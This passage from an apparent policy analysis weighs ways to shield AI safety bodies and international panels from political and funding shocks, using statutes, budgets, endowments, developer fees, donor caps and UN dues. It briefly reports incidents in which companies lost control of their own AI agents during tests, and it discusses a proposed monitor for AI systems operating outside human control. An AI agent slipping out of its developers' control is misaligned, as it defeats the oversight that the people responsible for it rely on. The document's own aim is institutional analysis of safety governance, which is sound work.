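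Kingdon's prediction about prepared proposals therefore holds up only in part, because having a proposal ready helped less than having one that suited the people in power. Audits, incident reports and talks with China all existed as ideas before the summer. Bills that would have made some of these duties binding also existed, but the administration chose measures that required no vote in Congress. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice-President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

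The accord could make a binding law less likely if politicians treat the problem as solved, which Kingdon thought was one way a policy window could close. But its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", and supporters of a law can quote that to the companies that signed. The Force's recommendations will give Congress another occasion to consider a binding law.

Outside the United States, the incidents may have contributed to Britain's extra funding for UK AISI and to the September statement by 22 leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic responded more quickly, pausing some of their training in August.

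### How a security crisis can reduce sharing

Wilkinson and colleagues describe how a crisis can bring countries together, but a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a model may instead want to keep it secret. The more a model can help hackers, the more reason officials have to restrict access to it. That was the stated concern behind the September request that kept new American models from British testers.

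Security officials gained influence in Washington in 2026. The head of the Super Intelligence Force also runs the intelligence agencies, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who has repeatedly called Anthropic a supply chain risk. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and people or companies that commit fraud. Those dangers are real, but they did not cause the summer's incidents, in which American companies lost control of their own agents during tests. A government that mainly looks for foreign enemies may be less interested in sharing what it learns about such failures.

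Secrecy can also exclude domestic companies. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other developers to clear up confusion about the rules for advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government kept the resulting rules private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Companies cannot adjust their testing to a common standard they have not seen, and foreign regulators who want their rules to be compatible with American ones have the same problem.

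Some secrecy is necessary. The firms that found the PHP flaws were right not to publish them before a fix was ready, and the early leak forced governments to shut down their sites in a hurry. Deciding who needs to know, and when, is difficult. WannaCry spread using a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and kept secret until hackers leaked it. If the agency had told Microsoft about the underlying flaw years earlier, British hospitals would have had much longer to install the fix.

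The Force has also pushed for more openness in at least one case. RMF24 reports that Clayton demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic toward both the public and the affected organisations. A security agency can therefore get more information about incidents shared while restricting access to models.

Shocks have both restricted and revived nuclear cooperation between allies. Britain and Canada helped the United States build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In early 1946, while Congress was considering a law on atomic energy, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senators tightened the bill, changing a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control". The resulting law stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with its wartime partners. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United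 States decided it needed its allies' help and resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain the following year. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb, so it had something to offer in return.

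## Which arrangements protect coordination from shocks

Insulation means designing an institution or budget so that a later government or donor can't easily undo it. It protects the designers' mistakes as well as their good ideas. The 1946 law blocked nuclear cooperation with Britain for more than a decade, and a law requiring cooperation might have lasted just as long. No form of insulation stops every kind of shock.

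| Design | Shock it guards against | What can still undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding an institute by statute | A new government closes it or changes its mission | A new law, an empty budget or hostile leadership | Mistakes take longer to correct |
| Multi-year budget | Yearly cuts and late budgets | A new spending plan | Less money for new priorities |
| Endowment | Any government or donor leaves | A market crash or a change of control | A very large sum up front |
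| Fees on developers | Cuts to public spending | Repeal, or hostile leadership | Influence for the companies that pay |
| Limit on one donor's share | The largest donor leaves | Several donors leave together | Turning money away |
| Assessed contributions | A member country stops giving | Late payment | Members must first agree on the shares |

### Founding an institute by statute

A statute would give an institute like CAISI duties that a government could end only by winning a vote. How long that takes depends on who has to agree. An American president needs both houses of Congress, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. In the EU, the Commission has to propose the change, and the European Parliament and most national governments have to approve it. A British government with a large majority can move much faster, and in April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency law on the steel industry in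 a single day. A statute would therefore protect CAISI better than UK AISI, though it could give UK AISI the power to demand models.

Legislators can also close an institution by cutting off its funding. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get independent scientific advice. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and stopped funding the office the next year, so it closed, although the law that created it has never been repealed. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of the American federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that changes in political control were a major cause.

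A determined president may dismantle an institution created by statute without waiting for Congress. Congress established the United States Institute of Peace in 1984, with an independent board, and the institute had its own headquarters. In March 2025 the Trump administration removed most of the board, took over the building and dismissed nearly all the staff. A judge ruled in May that the takeover was unlawful, but an appeals court let the administration keep control while it appealed. By then the institute's partners had lost the people they worked with.

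### What the EU AI Act shows about statutes

The EU AI Act is the best available test of how a statute on AI holds up under pressure, because governments and companies both pressed for changes before it had fully taken effect. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start on the same day, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products a year later.

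In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause to the EU AI Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun. The first will now start in December 2027, 16 months late, and the rest in August 2028, 12 months late.

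President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, while the EU needed just over eight months to postpone duties that it had spent more than three years writing. Eight months gives partners time to object or make other plans, but it probably protected coordination less than its length suggests. Once the Commission had proposed a delay, companies had good reason to stop spending money to meet a deadline that would probably move.

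The Omnibus was also partly a correction, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were meant to use to show compliance. A law that nobody could amend would have forced companies to meet duties whose details were still missing. Lobbying and the unfinished standards both favored a delay, so the case cannot show how much either mattered.

The enforcement powers over general-purpose models started on time. Developers had already been subject to duties under these rules for a year, and an official code of practice gave them a way to comply. The rules also affect far fewer companies than the high-risk rules do. The timing suggests that legislators find it easier to postpone duties that have not started than to remove duties that companies already follow, although one law is weak evidence for a general pattern.

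A law can weaken through lack of enforcement even if nobody amends it. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer but does not require it to. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If such a threat made the Commission more lenient, foreign partners might not notice for some time because the text of the Act would stay the same.

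### Budgets that last longer than a year

A multi-year budget lets an institute hire people and promise work to partners without waiting for the next annual vote. Under a 2009 law, for example, Congress approves money for US veterans' hospitals a year in advance. When the government shut down in October 2013, those hospitals stayed open, while the department that runs them sent home more than 7,000 benefits employees whose jobs had no advance funding.

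UK AISI's funding plan to March 2030 offers less protection than the American arrangement, because Parliament still votes the money every year and the government can revise its plan. A fixed plan also protects less as it gets older. At the start of the last year of a four-year plan, an institute knows its budget for only that year. If the government instead added a new fourth year annually, the institute would always know its next four budgets. If a later, hostile government stopped adding years, the institute would still have time to find other money. However, ministers would have less to spend on anything new, including unforeseen dangers.

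An endowment gives more protection because the institute invests a large sum and spends the returns, so it needs no further funding decisions from anyone. If it spends 4% a year, replacing UK AISI's annual budget of £60 million would take £1.5 billion, which is 25 years of that budget. A government with that much money for AI safety might do more good by spending it sooner, since nobody knows whether today's testing methods will still be useful in 25 years.

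Endowed institutions also cut spending when markets fall. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) found that American universities paid out less than their own rules called for after large losses, but did not pay out more after large gains. This protected the fund at the expense of the work it supports. An AI safety endowment that held shares in AI companies would have the same weakness as donors whose wealth depends on those companies.

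### Fees on developers

A fee on the companies that create the risk would fund testing even if governments cut public spending. The fee would not need to be large. If five developers shared UK AISI's £60 million a year equally, each would pay £12 million a year, or about 0.1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The fee would have to be compulsory, because a company that could stop paying would have power over its examiners.

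American drug regulation shows both how to design such a fee and what can go wrong. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help fund reviews of their products. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a set level, which discourages Congress from using the fees to replace public money. But the law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry, including deadlines for decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. A testing institute that promised developers quick results in return for fees could face the same pressure.

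The EU charges the largest online platforms a fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled their fee decisions because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the calculation method. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the error. The AI Act has no equivalent fee, so the AI Office depends on the EU budget.

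Protected income does not help an institution much if its own leaders oppose its work. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank, without an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, a new acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work. That July, Congress also cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

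### Limits on any one donor's share

Independent groups cannot rely on a statute, so they have to protect themselves through their choice of funders. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international organisation that would use mostly public information to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. The paper estimates that the organisation would need about $50 million over its first two to three years.

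Bollinger and colleagues want philanthropists to provide most of the monitor's funding. A government that paid for the monitor might push it to look for foreign threats and overlook failures at home, and a new government might cut it off. Foundations can plan beyond the next election and do not have to favour one country's companies. But Bollinger and colleagues point out that nobody elects a foundation, and that it can change its priorities faster than voters can change a government. Most current donors are American or British, so the monitor might concentrate on the dangers that worry people in those two countries.

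The paper proposes limiting the share that any one funder or region could provide, and having governments contribute jointly through international bodies. Company money that arrives through an intermediary would still count as company money. Developers could lend computing power and staff only under written agreements that gave them no say over what the monitor studied or published. The paper draws on 14 expert interviews about detecting such systems, but it does not test this funding model or say how high the limits should be.

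Limiting each donor's share of the budget can cost the monitor a lot of money. Under a 20% cap, a monitor with $10 million from smaller donors could accept only $2.5 million of a foundation's $20 million offer. Refusing every funder with ties to AI developers or their investors would cost even more, because the monitor would have to compete for about a fifth of the money expected for AI safety in 2026.

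While an organisation is young, rewarding it for finding new donors may work better than a fixed limit. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts to a grantee dollar for dollar. The grantee can then grow and diversify its funding at the same time, though it still depends on Coefficient to keep the offer open.

### Assessed contributions and the UN's missing cash

International bodies can ask their members for voluntary gifts or charge them compulsory dues, which the UN calls assessed contributions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, relies on gifts. Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya* reports that the United States gave it about $1.7 million a year under President Biden and nothing in the first half of 2025. The IPCC's chair warned that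 its next reports were at risk, and the panel considered moving meetings online and cutting translation. Most of its money helps scientists from poorer countries take part, so they are likely to lose the most from a shortage. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the shortage in November 2026.

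The sum is tiny for a rich government, yet other members had not closed the gap. Compulsory dues are supposed to prevent such gaps. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget whether or not its president supports the UN, and a member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

But the UN cannot make a member pay on time. It began 2026 with no cash reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. In July its controller said that cash for the regular budget would run out after August. In September the United States paid $725 million, about one year's share. Members still owed $1.46 billion for the regular budget, and one country owed more than 90% of it, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*. By then 141 countries had paid in full.

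An old accounting rule made the UN's cash shortage worse by requiring it to credit members with any money left unspent at the end of a budget period, even money it had never received. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the General Assembly suspended this rule for four years. Without the change, the UN would have given up $420 million in January 2027. The suspension is a cheap way to protect the UN from funding shocks, since members lose only credits that were not backed by cash.

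Cutting the budget gives less protection from shocks. The UN abolished about 2,900 posts in January 2026 when it reduced its regular budget by about 7% to $3.45 billion, but *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) points out that a smaller budget does not solve the problem of late payment. Unpaid dues do remain a debt, so the United States still owes the UN what it has not paid, whereas the IPCC cannot claim voluntary contributions it never received.

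### Who pays for the two scientific reports on AI

Governments receive regular scientific assessments of advanced AI from two main sources, the International AI Safety Report and a newer UN panel. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, so the two are less independent than their separate funding suggests.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
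| Origin | The Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Who pays | Mainly the British government, which commissions it | The UN's existing budget and voluntary donors |
| Secretariat | UK AISI, with staff at Mila, a Canadian research institute | The UN's digital office, with staff from two UN agencies |
| Latest report | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
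| Main exposure | A change of policy in London | The UN's cash shortage and a review in 2027 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine people at UK AISI in its secretariat. This arrangement protected the report from losing essential money or staff when the United States refused to back the second edition. It also means a British government could stop the report almost by itself. The experts who write it come from many countries and could look for another host, but they would lose the people who organise the work.

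The UN panel has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN to support the panel "within existing resources", meaning no new money from the regular budget. Governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if the UN makes them public. When a journalist asked in February 2026 how an organisation without money could support the panel, Secretary-General António Guterres replied that a purpose of global interest would attract funding, according to a UN transcript.

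The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on time in July, while the UN was running out of cash. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, list the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. They object that the report omits how much each donor gave and on what conditions. Without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel would survive the loss of its largest donor.

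The voluntary money also raises doubts about the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest over the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are not evidence that a donor changed a finding. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the members had full discretion over its content.

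The UN's cash crisis could still reach the panel through its staff. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's secretariat draws on staff from the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The United States provides about 8% of UNESCO's funding and is due to leave the agency at the end of December 2026. If any of these bodies recalled its staff, the panel's members, who also have other jobs, would have to do more of the work themselves. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, so the next budget year matters more to the panel than the last one did.

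The panel faces its largest political risk at about the same time, when the General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel continues on its present terms. The United States let the founding resolution pass by consensus, but in February 2026 its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate", as Euronews (2026) reports. Two Americans still serve on the panel because members represent only themselves.

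### What research says about how international bodies end

In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied more than 500 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that over a third had ended. Outside shocks such as wars were a leading cause. Organisations were more likely to die if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure. The Network has all three weaknesses, since it began in 2024 with ten members and has no large secretariat of its own.

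*Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra, 2021) followed 150 organisations from 1945 to 2018. Of the design features it tested, only the size of the secretariat was clearly related to survival. A large staff may help an organisation adapt, find new work and win over sceptical members. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, so hiring more people would not necessarily save an organisation its members no longer wanted.

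An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Julia Gray examined international economic organisations in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) and judged that about 52% were working and 10% were effectively dead. The other 38% were "zombies", which still held meetings but made little progress toward their goals. An AI body that kept its name and annual meeting but lost its testers would be in this group. Gray found that organisations did better when they could attract good staff and let them act independently.

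The conditions on funding also affect the work. Donors often earmark gifts, restricting them to a particular purpose. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compared 7,571 projects that six development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Earmarked projects performed worse and were less cost-effective, which the study attributes partly to the extra reporting that donors demand. A scientific panel is very different from a road or irrigation project, but its small secretariat would have even less time to write separate reports for several donors. However, a government may give nothing if it cannot choose what its money pays for.

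### The case against insulation

Insulating AI safety bodies from politics poses a serious democratic problem. Trump's party promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and voters then elected him. If CAISI had been able to carry on exactly as before, officials would have overruled an election. A privately funded monitor would be even further from voters' control, because they could not remove its donors.

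Insulation is also risky when people are still learning what the problem is. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and they are now the part of the Act that matters most for advanced AI. If the EU had made its first draft almost impossible to amend, it would have protected a law without those rules. The same could happen to a testing institute if its statute covered only the dangers known in 2026 and new ones appeared by 2030.

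Isolation from politics can also make a body less useful, because governments can ignore a panel they had no part in creating. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that scientific bodies need political legitimacy as well as independence, and that bodies that fail to balance the two lose authority and decline.

Regular reviews answer part of this objection. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the law every four years and lets it update the computing threshold for the riskiest models without a new law. A review is safer than an expiry date because the law continues unless legislators change it. With an expiry date, a few opponents or simple delay can end an arrangement that most legislators want to keep. For example, an American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats expired on 30 September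 2025. It had wide support in both parties, but Congress was in a budget dispute and took six weeks to revive it, and then only temporarily.

When an insulated body publishes its results, voters and legislators can judge whether it deserves its protection, and others can keep using its methods if it closes. Mengesha gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for nuclear incidents, which lets countries understand each other's warnings without first agreeing on terms. But the most important test results may be too dangerous to publish. A parliamentary committee could read them in private, though it would need members with enough time and expertise to understand them.

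These safeguards have two weaknesses. First, a hostile government can use an official review to do damage, and no rule can reliably distinguish a correction from sabotage in advance. Second, national legislatures answer only to their own voters. If Congress closed CAISI after a careful public review, people in Kenya or Singapore who relied on its findings would have had no say.

The democratic objection to insulating a body from politics is weaker if the body measures risks than if it decides what to do about them. An elected government can still reject the advice of an insulated institute that tests models and publishes what it can. But an insulated regulator could keep a product off the market against the government's wishes, so it needs closer oversight and a clearer way for legislators to overrule it.
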